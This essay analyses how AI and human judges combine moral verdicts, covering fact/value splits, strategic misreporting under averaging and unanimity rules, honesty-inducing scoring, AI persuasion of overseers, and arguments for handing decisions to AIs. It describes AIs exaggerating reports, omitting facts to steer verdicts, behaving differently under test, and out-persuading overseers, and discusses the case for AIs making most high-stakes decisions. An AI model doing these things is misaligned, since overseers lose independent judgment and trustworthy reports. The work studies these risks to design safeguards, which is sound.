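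An overseer whose only job is to supply values may recognize that an action is wrong without being able to say which principle it violates. If she is never asked about the action itself, that judgment would be lost.

### Do facts come free of values?

The sociologist Max Weber made the most famous case for separating facts from values, according to Thacher, who criticizes it. Weber thought that scientists stop fully understanding the facts once they bring in their own value judgments. *Making Better use of Scientific Knowledge*, which Hammond later wrote with two colleagues, adds that failing to separate facts and values wastes knowledge and causes unnecessary disputes.

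The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that facts and values can't be completely separated, because many words describe and evaluate at once, his best-known example being "cruel." An AI that calls a patient "uncooperative" both describes what he did and criticizes him for it. Putnam didn't deny that facts and values differ, and he complained that people misheard him as doing so. Dividing the work between humans and AI requires only a workable distinction. For example, the AI could report that the patient refused his medication on three of the last five days, and leave the human to decide what to make of that.

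But plain language doesn't remove every value judgment. *An Evaluation of Police Handgun Ammunition*, a US government report from the time of the Denver dispute, compared cartridges by their potential to incapacitate people. The comparison is factual, but choosing that quality as the one to measure required a value judgment.

The philosopher Richard Rudner raised a different objection in 1953. Evidence never makes a claim certain, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is a question of value. Suppose the AI reports "A would benefit more" whenever it is over 50% sure. A human who thinks that wrongly passing over B is four times as bad as wrongly refusing A should want the AI to be at least 80% sure before she chooses A. If the AI is 70% sure and reports only that A would benefit more,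 she will choose A, though she would have chosen B had she known the figure.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists should report probabilities and let others decide when to act. This solves the problem of the last dose, because the human can compare 70% with her own threshold. Rudner had anticipated this reply and pointed out that settling on a probability also means accepting a claim. The AI may have to decide whether an unclear scan shows a tumor before it can report 70%.

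It is also hard to show that something is harmless. Mazur (1981), in *Separating Disputes Over Facts from Disputes Over Values*, considers a "science court" that would rule on factual disputes, and imagines an opponent of apple juice who claims that drinking five gallons a year is harmful. The judges would have to decide how many failed searches for harm are enough to reject the claim, and that depends partly on what is at stake.

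Heather Douglas concludes that science can't be free of social and ethical values, particularly when it informs policy. But *The Myth of Objective Scientists*, a critical review in Issues in Science and Technology of one of her books, complains that she still thinks value-free science is possible in certain circumstances.

These objections are strongest against an AI that reports only its conclusions about uncertain facts. They matter less when it gives probabilities and identifies its borderline calls, because the human can then check how much the answer depends on them. An AI that is right about facts 95% of the time will probably make few borderline calls that change a verdict, but those few are likely to be in the hardest cases.

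### Who chooses the premises?

A split also gives power to whoever decides what the premises are because, as List shows, a group's verdict can depend on that choice. The three judges in the table give A the dose if they vote on whether A would benefit more and whether benefit should decide. If the same judges, with the same opinions, vote instead on whether A would benefit more and whether to give A the dose, A doesn't get it, and it follows from their votes that benefit should not decide.

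The result also depends on who settles the facts and who settles the values. If the AI settles the facts and the first human settles the values, A gets the dose. If they swap roles, both answers are no.

Choosing which facts to report has a similar effect. Suppose A would benefit more and benefit usually should decide, but B is still waiting only because the hospital lost his paperwork last week. If the AI leaves this out, the human may apply sound values to true statements and still reach the wrong verdict. The 85.5% in the example assumes that the two premises cover everything that matters. The AI could omit the lost paperwork by accident or to steer the verdict.

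Baum and Slavkovik's example shows how much of this selection is moral. An AI must decide whether to censor a social media post containing the "Napalm Girl" photograph from the Vietnam War. The photograph shows a naked child and documents the horrors of war, and the woman it portrays is still alive. Deciding that these facts matter and weighing them are both part of what Baum and Slavkovik call moral evaluation. A later stage sorts the options into permissible and impermissible, which needs its own standard. For example, if leaving the post up scores 4 moral points and censoring it scores 3, a rule that permits anything above zero allows both.

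A human who supplies the values would therefore have to choose the relevant considerations, weigh them and set the standard. She could list the considerations before she sees the AI's report, as Denver's policymakers fixed their aims before they had the ratings. To learn of anything unusual about the case, like the lost paperwork, she would need a second source, such as a nurse or another AI whose only task is to look for what the first AI left out.

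### When facts change values

Learning the facts often changes people's values, sometimes for good reason, but fixing the values in advance assumes that it won't. Someone may say that benefit should decide who gets scarce doses, then change her mind when she learns that disabled patients would almost never get one under this rule. Justice Marshall claimed that better information would change people's moral verdicts on the death penalty in the same way.

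A split could lose most of its advantage if the human judges values without knowing the facts of the case. Suppose she is right about values 90% of the time when she knows the facts, but only 82% of the time when she answers in the abstract. If she answers in the abstract, the split gets both premises right 77.9% of the time, barely better than the AI's 76% on its own.

Telling her the facts first restores her judgment, but then the AI influences both premises. A slanted report could change what she values as well as what she believes, and she would then no longer be a safeguard as a separate judge. One compromise is to have her state her values, read the AI's report, and then revise her values if she wants to, with both answers recorded. If her revisions usually move toward what the AI would have chosen, either she is learning or it is steering her. Overseers could test which by giving other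 people the same facts from a different source and seeing whether they revise their values in the same direction.

She should also give her own verdict on the whole case. If it contradicts the verdict that follows from her values and the AI's facts, she may have the facts wrong. But those premises may also have left out something she noticed but couldn't name, so these cases need review before anyone acts.

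## What happens when a judge misreports to sway the joint decision?

The rules for combining judgments treat each judge's report as honest. For example, a split between facts and values works only if the AI reports the facts it believes and the human reports the values she holds. But a judge who knows the rule can work out how its report will change the decision, and may misreport its judgment to get a result it prefers. This is called strategic reporting, and either judge can do it, even without bad motives.

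### Exaggerating to move an average

Suppose a rule averages two estimates of the probability that an action is right, with a weight of 0.7 on the AI's and 0.3 on the human's. The AI believes 0.2 and the human believes 0.8. If both report honestly, the result is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.38. If the AI wants the result as close as possible to 0.2, it should report 0, which gives 0.24. Similarly, the human can raise the result to 0.44 by reporting 1 while the AI is honest.

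If both exaggerate as far as they can, the result is 0.30, and neither can get closer to its own view by changing its report. That figure is simply the human's weight. More generally, this is what happens when each judge knows the other's view and adjusts until neither can gain:

| AI's real view | Human's real view | Honest average | Result when both misreport |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
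| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.20 |

In the first two rows, the result no longer depends on how strongly either judge holds its view. In the third, the result exactly matches the AI's true judgment, and in the fourth it exactly matches the human's, despite her smaller weight.

Multiplying the judges' odds is even easier to exploit. If the AI honestly reports 20% and the human 80%, the pooled figure is 50%, but if the AI reports 1% instead, the pooled figure drops to about 4%. A rule that lets one judge decide unless the other is certain has a similar weakness, because the other can falsely claim to be certain.

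A judge that cares only about getting the right answer may still exaggerate if it thinks the rule gives it too little weight. Suppose the AI thinks it deserves a weight of 0.9, so it believes the best estimate is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26. It can get that result by reporting 0.03 instead of 0.2. The human may think she deserves a weight of 0.5, so she believes the best estimate is 0.50. Even a report of 1 raises the joint estimate only to 0.44, so she reports 1.

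If the AI is right about how much weight its judgment deserves, its exaggeration makes the decision more accurate. But an AI that overrates itself would exaggerate too, and the reports alone don't show whether it does. Exaggeration also makes the records less informative. When the human reports 0.8, the AI's best way to pull the average toward its own view is to report 0 whenever that view is 0.24 or lower. A developer could learn from past cases to read those zeros as something like 0.15, but couldn't tell an AI that believed 0.24 from one that believed 0.01.

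### Voting against one's own judgment

Judges can also misreport when they all want the better alternative to win. Austen-Smith and Banks (1996), in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, showed that the usual proofs of the jury theorem assume that everyone votes sincerely, and that sincere voting isn't generally rational even with this shared goal. If everyone in their model votes sincerely, someone could do better by changing her vote while the others kept theirs, so sincere voting by everyone is not a Nash equilibrium.

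Misreporting can improve the joint decision because a vote matters only when it changes the result, which tells the voter something about how the other judge voted. Suppose an AI that is right 90% of the time proposes actions, and a human who is right 80% of the time can veto them. Suppose also that half of all possible actions are right, the two judges' mistakes are independent, and blocking a right action is as bad as allowing a wrong one. The human's verdict matters only if the AI has approved. Even if she privately objects, the odds are then 9 to 4 that the AI is right, so she should approve. The pair is right 85% of the time if she votes honestly and 90% of the time if she always approves.

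The overseer would object honestly if she thought a wrongful act was more than 2.25 times as bad as a needless refusal. The veto becomes worth having at the same threshold. Austen-Smith and Banks found the same link for equally competent voters, who are rational to follow their own evidence when the voting rule is the best one for votes cast that way. A badly chosen rule therefore encourages even well-meaning judges to misreport. It also misleads anyone who studies the votes, because this overseer appears to agree with every action the AI approves even though she privately objects to 26% of them.

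Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, applied this reasoning to juries that must be unanimous to convict. A juror's vote matters only if all the others vote to convict, which would be strong evidence of guilt if they were voting honestly. A juror who privately thinks the defendant is innocent may therefore vote guilty. The same would happen on a panel of overseers who must all approve an action. Suppose each overseer is right 80% of the time, their errors are independent, half the proposed actions should be approved, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. In the equilibrium where all overseers use the same strategy, one who thinks an action should be rejected still approves it 29% of the time on a panel of three and 81% of the time on a panel of twelve.

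| Panel that must be unanimous | Wrong actions allowed if all are honest | Right actions blocked if all are honest | Wrong actions allowed if all are strategic | Right actions blocked if all are strategic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 judges | 0.8% | 49% | 7.9% | 37% |
| 12 judges | almost none | 93% | 13.9% | 37% |

If judges vote strategically under a unanimity rule, adding more of them makes the panel more likely to allow a wrong action, which the rule is meant to prevent. A majority vote of three honest judges would make each kind of mistake 10.4% of the time.

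People do vote this way in experiments. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) tested groups of three and six and found that under unanimity a large fraction of participants voted for the equivalent of conviction when their own evidence pointed to innocence. The model explained individual votes well but was less accurate for group decisions. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* extends the model to include mistrials and communication between jurors. Communication can help because jurors who share their evidence before voting don't have to guess what the others know.

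Strategic voting is less worrying when the judges share a goal. The set of voting strategies that best serves that goal is an equilibrium, because no judge can improve the result by changing only her own vote. Some equilibrium is therefore always at least as good as honest voting. For example, if an AI is right 95% of the time and two humans are each right 80% of the time, an honest majority vote is right 94.4% of the time. If one human always votes yes and the other always votes no, the AI decides every case and the group is right 95% of the time. But the judges have to find the good equilibrium, and in moral disagreements they often don't share a goal.

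### Rules that leave no opening

Dietrich and List (2007), in *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation*, ask which voting rules can't be manipulated. A rule is manipulable if a judge who disagrees with the group on some question could change the group's answer to hers by misreporting her judgments. They prove that a rule can't be manipulated exactly when the group's answer to each question depends only on the judges' answers to that question and extra support for an answer never causes the group to drop it.

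Majority voting on a single yes-or-no question has both properties, but voting on premises does not. In the case of the hospital's last dose, the AI and the first human both opposed giving it to patient A, but majority votes on the two premises gave it to A anyway. The AI could have prevented this by denying that A would benefit more, or the first human by denying that benefit should decide, although each accepted the premise they would have denied. The patients' outcomes might later expose the AI's lie, but nobody could check whether the human had lied about what should decide.

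Whether judges misreport depends on what they care about. Dietrich and List distinguish judges who want the group to accept the right reasons from judges who care only about the verdict. Voting on premises gives judges who care about the reasons no incentive to misreport. If everyone cares only about the verdict, voting on premises and voting directly on the verdict have equilibria that produce the same decision. So asking judges for their reasons doesn't keep them honest if they only want a particular outcome.

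When the questions are logically connected, as premises and conclusions are, only a dictatorship prevents manipulation if the procedure must also accept any consistent set of opinions, always give complete and consistent answers, and allow every question to go either way. With one AI and one human, that means always following the same judge. Requiring them to agree also prevents manipulation, but leaves a question open whenever they disagree. Larger panels can use supermajorities, which may also leave questions open. For two premises and a verdict, Dietrich and List's formula requires more than three quarters of the judges to accept a proposition before the panel does.

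Dietrich and List assume that a judge wants the group's decision to match her own judgment. The human who never uses her veto approves because she thinks the AI probably knows better. Her behavior is therefore consistent with their results, even though a veto on a single question has both of the properties that rule out manipulation.

Even a dictatorship doesn't guarantee honesty. Dietrich and List describe an oil company owner who accepts that carbon emissions cause global warming but would rather the group denied it. As the sole judge, she would lie. Following the AI alone therefore removes its need to exaggerate, but it could still misreport if it wants something other than what it judges to be right.

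### Sealed reports and medians

The simplest precaution is to collect both reports before either judge sees the other's. Kube and Puppe (2009), in *(When and how) do voters try to manipulate?*, ran an experiment with Borda elections, in which voters rank the options and each rank earns points. Surprisingly few people manipulated their votes, even when they were better informed about the other voters' preferences. Manipulation rose significantly when they also saw the others' actual votes.

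Sealing the reports, so that neither judge sees the other's before submitting, makes exaggeration risky. Suppose the AI has 70% of the weight, believes 0.2, and reports 0 because it expects the human to say 0.8. If she says 0.1 instead, the weighted average is 0.03, which is further from the AI's view than the 0.17 an honest report would have produced. But the AI may be good at predicting her report, since models' ratings of familiar moral scenarios have closely matched people's averages. An overseer who has worked with the same AI for months may also be able to predict its report. Sealing also prevents the exchange of evidence that helps judges who share a goal, so it makes sense to seal the first reports and allow discussion afterward.

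Another option is to take the median instead of the mean. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, studied voters who each have a favorite point on a line and like other points less the further they are from it. He showed that every rule that is efficient, treats all voters alike and never rewards lying takes the median of the real votes plus some fixed extra votes, known as phantom voters. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) connects this description to others that researchers had found separately.

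With two judges there is one phantom. If the phantom is at 0.5, the AI reports 0.2 and the human reports 0.8, the median is 0.5. The AI gains nothing by reporting 0, because the median stays at 0.5, and reporting anything above 0.5 would move the result away from its own view.

A version for judges of unequal weight puts the phantom at 0.3 when the human's figure is higher and at 0.7 when the AI's is. With honest reports, it produces the results in the last column of the first table, the same decisions as when both judges exaggerate under the weighted average. But the median also gives an honest record of what each judge thinks, which makes it possible to measure their reliability and error correlation.

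Medians discard information about how far apart the judges are. If three equally good judges make independent, normally distributed errors, the median has an error variance of 0.45 times that of a single judge, compared with 0.33 for the mean. So the mean is better when the judges would be honest anyway. People also don't always respond to the median as theory predicts. In an experiment in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems* (Puppe and Rollmann, 2021), people who divided a budget among projects under the mean cast extreme votes when it was easy to see that this was their best strategy. The results were mixed under a median adjusted to fit the budget.

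### Paying for honesty

If the true answer eventually becomes known, developers can score the judges. The Brier score, the squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, rewards honesty. A judge who believes 0.2 and reports r expects a score of

0.2(1 − r)² + 0.8r²

which is lowest at r = 0.2. The honest report has an expected score of 0.16 and a report of 0 has an expected score of 0.20.

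That is enough for a judge who cares only about the score. A judge who also cares about the decision will still exaggerate a little, because a small exaggeration barely lowers the score but moves the decision in proportion to its size. Suppose the AI's own view is 0.2, the human reports 0.8, and the joint result gives the AI a weight of 0.7 and the human 0.3. If the AI cares as much about the squared distance between the joint result and its own view as about its score, its best report is 0.12. If it cares a tenth as much about the decision, its best report is 0.19.

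For moral questions, though, we may never learn the true answer. Peer prediction instead scores each judge on how well her answer predicts another judge's. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time and the human 80%, their errors are independent, and yes and no are equally likely. They then agree on 74% of questions, so the scorer treats the human's yes as a 74% forecast that the AI will say yes, and her no as a 26% forecast. If the AI is honest, she expects a Brier score of 0.19 for telling the truth and 0.42 for lying, where lower is better.

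If both judges always say yes, whatever they believe, each scores 0.07, which is more than they would score by answering honestly. Judges who can coordinate therefore have a reason to ignore the questions, and two copies of one model might coordinate without communicating. The method also lowers the score of a judge who knows that the other makes a particular mistake and refuses to repeat it.

The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, is designed for larger groups. Each person gives her own answer and estimates what share of the group will give each answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than the group predicted. Suppose 30% of a panel says that an action is wrong and 70% says that it isn't, while the panel's average estimates (geometric means) were 20% and 80%. Those who said it was wrong each earn ln(30/20) = 0.41 points, and the others each lose 0.13.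 A second score rewards accurate estimates.

This favors honesty because a person's own opinion is evidence of what others think. People who hold an opinion usually expect it to be more common than others do, so a person's true answer is the one most likely to exceed the group's prediction. She therefore benefits from answering honestly even when she is in the minority.

The method needs a large group whose members start from similar assumptions, so one human and one AI aren't enough. Adding copies of the AI doesn't help, because their answers aren't separate evidence. The method also rewards sincere answers even when they are wrong, so doctors who believed they should hide terminal diagnoses from patients could all score well.

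### How honest are the judges?

Developers and outside testing institutes reported in 2025 and 2026 that frontier models sometimes mislead people in tests, for example by concealing what they have done, and sometimes behave differently because they recognize that they are being tested. Many of these tests were designed to provoke deception, so they don't show how often an AI would misreport its moral judgments in ordinary use. But these findings make it risky to assume that an AI that reports honestly in tests will do so afterward.

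If an AI's weight of 0.7 in a joint rule is based on its answers to questions it recognized as a test, the weight may be too high for real cases. Mixing audited cases with ordinary ones would help, as long as the AI can't tell them apart. If it misreports on 2% of cases, a random audit of 100 has an 87% chance of including at least one misreport, though the auditors still have to notice it.

Human overseers also have reasons to misreport. If a hospital blames an overseer for every harmful action she approves but overlooks needless refusals, she may object to actions she thinks are right. If it instead measures how many cases she clears, she may approve them without reading them, and so report a judgment she never made. An audit therefore has to cover the human as well as the AI, and people, too, behave differently when they know someone is checking.

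### Changing the other judge's mind

An AI can also try to sway the joint decision by changing what the human believes. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared human and AI persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In most of the conversations, the participant rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100 before and after a human or an AI tried to persuade them. The 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, had researched the topics and could win cash prizes. The debaters moved people's ratings 8.3 points further than a neutral conversation did, and the AI moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

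Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% for human persuaders, depending on the group. In a separate experiment, the AI raised more money for charity than professional fundraisers did.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited its messages to about the length and speed of a debater's, it made about 12 and was only as persuasive as debaters who had practiced against it. Persuasion depended more on the number of claims than on how many were accurate, and people were barely more likely to feel lied to when more of the claims were false.

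If the AI persuaded the human in the first example to move 13 points toward its view, from 0.8 to 0.67, the honest average would fall from 0.38 to 0.34. The AI could change the average more by reporting 0, but sealed reports, medians and scoring rules wouldn't prevent the persuasion, because she would be honestly reporting her new opinion. Her judgment would no longer be independent of the AI's, even if the AI had persuaded her of something true.

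The study is limited as evidence about overseers because the participants were online volunteers who didn't know whether they were talking to a person or a machine, the topics were public policies, and the researchers had instructed the AI to persuade. Among people who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. But an overseer usually decides soon after reading the AI's argument, when its effect is strongest, and she may read its arguments every day. It is still unknown whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

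Limiting the length of the AI's messages would weaken its influence but not remove it, since the debaters it matched were persuasive too. Keeping the human's sealed first verdict on record, even if she later changes her mind, is a stronger protection. The AI's first verdict should be sealed and kept as well, because language models often drop a correct answer when a user insists that it is wrong.

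## Should a more reliable AI treat human disagreement as evidence?

Suppose both judges report honestly, and the human objects to an action that the AI is 90% sure is right. The voting formulas give her objection a weight, but they assume that a better judge has a reason to count it at all. Philosophers have debated the closely related question of how to respond when someone who may be a better or worse judge than you disagrees with you.

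### Replacing your reasons or adding to them

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that a legitimate authority's instructions replace your own reasons for acting rather than being weighed against them. Linda Zagzebski extended this idea, called pre-emption, from action to belief, and Arnon Keren has defended a similar view. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, considers how pre-emption would apply to users of a very reliable AI, who would set aside their own reasons and believe whatever the AI concluded.

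The main argument for pre-emption is the track-record argument. If the AI is right more often than a person is, any compromise between their views moves the result toward the less accurate judge. This is correct when the two judges give only verdicts, as the jury mathematics showed. The argument fails when the person can tell which questions she is better at, or when she knows something the AI doesn't.

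Lange prefers a total-evidence view, which draws on work by Jennifer Lackey, Katherine Dormandy and others. On this view, she adds the AI's answer to her own reasons. She should withhold deference in four situations:

- The question lies outside the field in which someone has validated the AI.
- There is evidence that the AI is biased or keeps making the same errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI disagrees with it.
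- She has independent reasons that the AI plausibly didn't consider.

Otherwise she defers. In practice this is closer to pre-emption with exceptions than to a weighted average, because her reading of evidence the AI has also seen usually changes nothing. *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* (Lackey 2016) argues that we should neither always add an authority's reasons to our own nor always replace ours with them.

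For moral decisions, the fourth exception probably matters most. Elga (2006) shows how to handle it in *Reflection and Disagreement*. In his example, a weather forecaster gives rain a 5% chance, but she doesn't know that he has secretly seeded the clouds. He should adopt the probability she would give if she knew. An overseer can find out what the AI would conclude with her information by telling it what it missed and asking again, as Lange also suggests. If she can tell that something is wrong but not what, however, the AI can use only her verdict.

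These views are mostly about what the weaker judge should do, and none of them gives the stronger judge a reason to ignore dissent. Pre-emption can even remove the evidence, because an overseer who adopts the AI's answer before reporting her own will always agree with it. This is another reason to record her verdict before she sees the AI's.

### Disagreement between unequal judges

Elga is best known for the equal weight view, on which you should give an epistemic peer's conclusion the same weight as your own. A peer is someone you consider as good as yourself at judging the question, but Elga argues that the view also extends to better and worse judges. His general rule, quoted in Wilson's *Disagreement, Equal Weight and Commutativity*, is that when an adviser disagrees with you, your probability of being right should equal the probability you would have given, before thinking the question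 through, to being right if such a disagreement arose.

For an AI that is right 90% of the time and a human who is right 80% of the time, the answer depends on phi, the correlation between their errors:

| Phi | Chance that the AI is right if she disagrees | Chance that the AI is right if she agrees |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | 97% |
| 0.25 | 75% | 94% |
| 0.56 | 90% | 90% |
| 0.67 | 100% | 89% |

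If the AI's and the human's errors are independent, her objection should lower the AI's confidence from 90% to 69%. As with a veto, this changes the decision only if a wrongful act is much worse than a needless refusal. If phi, the correlation between their errors, is 0.56, her objection should not change the AI's confidence. Above 0.56, it should raise the AI's confidence, because she rarely objects when the AI is wrong. A less reliable human's dissent is therefore usually evidence, but phi has to be measured to know whether that dissent should raise or lower the AI's confidence.

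Elga's main argument for equal weight is that without it, you could conclude that you are a better judge than your peer just by counting your disagreements and assuming that your peer made most of the mistakes. An AI could make the same error about its overseers. An AI that is 90% reliable and a human who is 80% reliable disagree on 26% of questions if their errors are independent, so an AI that blamed the human for every disagreement would rate her 74% reliable. Two such humans who both object should overrule the AI, because their combined odds of being right are 16 to 1 and its odds are 9 to 1. If the AI rates them at 74%, it puts their combined odds at only 8.1 to 1 and wrongly overrules them.

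David Christensen also thinks people should move their views toward those of a peer who disagrees. In his best-known example, two friends work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 and the other $45. Neither has independent reason to think the other made the mistake, so both should become less confident. If one of them were known to be better at arithmetic, she should still lose some confidence, but less.

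In *Peer disagreement and higher‐order evidence*, Kelly (2010) objects that splitting the difference ignores what the original evidence supports. He thinks a reasonable belief depends on both that evidence and the fact that others disagree. Someone who assessed the evidence correctly can therefore hold her view more firmly than someone who didn't, though enough independent dissenters can outweigh her reasoning.

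On Kelly's view, an AI that has reasoned well may discount a human objection more than the two track records imply. But an AI that has reasoned badly may be just as confident. Elga's rule uses only track records and an error correlation, so a developer could write it down in advance. Kelly's point matters most when a third party can check the reasoning and find, for example, that the objector misread "rats" as "stray cats."

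### When the AI can predict the objection

A stronger argument against asking the human is that a very capable AI may already know what she will say. Charlie Steiner makes this argument in reply to *Human AI complementarity*, by Bridgers, Jain and colleagues. They argue that humans must stay involved because their values keep changing, and an AI is unlikely to work out what they want in completely new situations without consulting them. Steiner expects AI to become able to predict human behavior even in new contexts. A committee reviewing an AI's proposal is a physical system, he says, so the AI could predict the committee's response and treat the prediction as feedback. The committee would then not need to meet if the prediction was accurate.

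Steiner's argument makes the committee's meeting unnecessary, but the committee's view still counts as evidence, even when the AI has only predicted it. Suppose the AI is 90% sure that an action is right and then predicts with certainty that the overseer, who is right 80% of the time, will object. If her errors are independent of its own, it should lower its confidence to 69% as soon as it makes the prediction, and hearing the objection should not change its confidence further.

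Once the AI has taken its prediction into account, Bayes' rule shows what hearing her can add:

odds that the action is right, after an objection = earlier odds × (chance she objects if the action is right) ÷ (chance she objects if it is wrong)

The chances in this formula are the AI's own, given everything it knows about her and the case. Suppose it is 90% sure in each of these cases:

| Case | Chance she objects if the action is right | Chance she objects if it is wrong | AI's confidence after an objection |
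|---|---|---|---|
| She objects to almost every disclosure of a terminal diagnosis | 95% | 99% | 89.6% |
| She rarely objects when a patient asks to go home | 2% | 40% | 31% |
| She sometimes ticks the wrong box | 6% | 6% | 90% |

In the first case, the AI expected her objection and learns almost nothing from it, whereas her unexpected approval would have raised its confidence to 98%. In the second case, her objection should reverse the decision. She may have noticed that the patient agrees to everything when his daughter is in the room. The third objection is also surprising, but it has nothing to do with whether the action is right. Her response therefore helps only if the AI couldn't fully predict it and the unpredicted part is related to the truth. Likewise, in graded forecasts, one judge improves on another only by adding information the other lacks.

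The AI's confidence limits which human objections can reverse its decision. If the AI is 90% sure, it expects to be wrong in 10 of 100 such cases, so at most 10 of the human's objections can be correct. For most of the objections to be correct, the human must object in fewer than 20 of the 100 cases. So if wrongly keeping a decision is as bad as wrongly reversing it, an objection can reverse the AI's decision only if the AI thought there was less than a 20% chance that the human would object. For an AI that is 99% sure, the limit is 2%.

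Developers could turn this into a procedure in which the AI records, before each decision, how likely the overseer is to object. A panel would review any objection whose predicted probability was below the limit. Developers could also use the records to check whether the AI can predict her objections. If it gave a 95% chance of objection in each of 100 cases and she objected in only 60, its claim to know her views in advance would be false.

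A human could surprise a very capable AI if she has seen something that isn't in the case file, or if her values have changed since the AI's training. Deliberation can also lead a group to an answer none of its members would have given alone. Models may also miss differences that people notice, as older models did with the reworded scenarios of Schröder and colleagues, though that test asked for the models' own ratings, not for predictions of what people would say. People's inconsistency will probably keep individual verdicts somewhat unpredictable for any AI, but the AI can learn little from this random variation.

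Steiner adds that a real committee is easier to manipulate than a predicted one, a fair point given how persuasive AI has become. But nobody can check a predicted committee without sometimes convening a real one. If the AI claims to predict overseers' verdicts correctly 95% of the time, comparing its predictions with 100 real verdicts would measure its accuracy with a standard error of about 2 percentage points. Overseers would have to repeat the test on new kinds of cases.

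Steiner also warns that we can't rely on an AI's ignorance about human behavior to keep it willing to accept correction. Similarly, the robot in the off-switch game has no reason to wait for the human once it is certain what she wants.

### Can people pass on moral verdicts like facts?

Many philosophers think there is something wrong with simply believing what an AI says about morality, even if the AI is the better judge and is right. Sarah McGrath argues that this objection is a puzzle for people who believe in objective moral facts. We accept a meteorologist's word about rain, so if there are moral facts too, it is unclear why accepting an expert's word about them should seem odd.

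Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, imagines an app that answers moral questions. He thinks relying on it is worst when people take their basic values from it. It is less troubling when they ask how to apply values they already hold, and it seems fine when they ask about the facts behind a moral judgment. He accepts that people can learn moral truths this way and often should, since refusing could lead them to act wrongly. But he thinks they lose a connection between their beliefs and their own character. For example, someone who looks up whether to be generous shows that she wants to do right, but she may not be generous.

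Alison Hills argues that deference does not pass on understanding. Someone who understands why an action is wrong can explain it in her own words and reach the right verdict in a similar case, which she may be unable to do if she has only looked up the answer.

These objections concern what kind of judge an overseer is or becomes, so they don't give her a reason to overrule a more accurate AI in the case at hand. But they matter for later cases, because an overseer who has learned a hundred verdicts without understanding them can't tell when the AI misapplies the principle behind them. Her approval in those cases is weak evidence that the AI is right.

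Howell's examples show that the ability to explain a verdict is also a poor test of whose dissent to count. Ursula reliably does and recommends the right thing but can't give good reasons for it. Alastair is a trained ethicist who can defend his views against anyone, but he is wrong because of a subtle philosophical error. An AI that counted only well-argued objections would listen to Alastair and ignore Ursula. Overseers should therefore measure how often a person's objections turn out to be right, whether or not the person can explain them.

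Howell considers a problem with choosing a moral expert by track record. To know that the expert was right in the past, you seem to need to judge moral questions well yourself, in which case you don't need to defer. He answers that you could check the expert on questions you can judge and then trust the expert on others. For an AI, this assumes that its reliability carries over to harder questions, which is the assumption overseers are least able to test.

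### Handing decisions to reflective AIs

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that humans should eventually let AIs make most high-stakes decisions. The author, Matthew Adelstein, expects AIs to become more virtuous than people, better at difficult practical judgments, and fast enough to keep up with rapid technological change. They should also revise their values in response to moral arguments. Almost every past society accepted practices that we now find appalling, and he thinks it would be suspicious if ours were the first to avoid serious moral error.

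He attaches conditions. There must be strong evidence that the AIs aren't scheming. They must also be good at philosophy, have stable preferences that change only for good reasons, and not want to make their current values permanent. They should have proved themselves on low-stakes decisions, such as running a company, and humans should spend a period making high-stakes decisions in consultation with them.

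He rejects keeping humans in charge with AI advice as a permanent arrangement. He says the AI will usually be right when the two disagree, and that giving a beginner a veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves would not improve Carlsen's play. The analogy doesn't account for unequal stakes, which can justify giving the weaker judge a veto. It also leaves out the option of an AI that makes the final decision but still counts human objections as evidence.

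His second argument is that people resist unwelcome moral advice. They correct the errors they don't mind correcting, so the errors that remain will be the ones they are most attached to, and they will object most strongly where they most need the AI. His example is the suffering of wild animals, which most people have never considered. The Bayesian formula partly supports him. If people would object to almost any unfamiliar moral proposal, their objection to a particular one is weak evidence that it is wrong. But their objection isn't evidence that the proposal is right either, and the AI's track record is least useful for such proposals, because there are few accepted answers to test the AI against.

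One serious objection in readers' comments on Forethought's newsletter is that solving alignment, and verifying that the solution will last, is difficult. Bentham's Bulldog replies in the comments that his claim is conditional and that people should hand over decisions only once they have such guarantees. He suggests asking philosophers whether an AI is better at philosophy than the best humans. But he points out that philosophers still disagree about basic questions, such as how to compare populations of different sizes, so their ratings would show which AI they admire, not necessarily which one is right.

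The other objection is that states and companies control AIs far more completely than anyone can control a person. They could build a virtuous AI, wait until people hand power to it, and then change it. Bentham's Bulldog answers that an AI controlled by powerful interests wouldn't be virtuous, but this doesn't address changes made after it gains power. He also proposes requiring AIs from several companies to agree on a plan. That would protect against one company changing its own model, but less well against honest mistakes, since models from different companies share many errors.

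This objection also limits the benefit of having the AI treat dissent as evidence. If someone has tampered with the AI, it may no longer weigh objections fairly, so some objections need to trigger a review that the AI doesn't control. Bentham's Bulldog wants any early handoff to be reversible through a legal process similar to a constitutional convention. People would need to know when to use that process, and one warning sign would be a sudden rise in objections that the AI had failed to predict.
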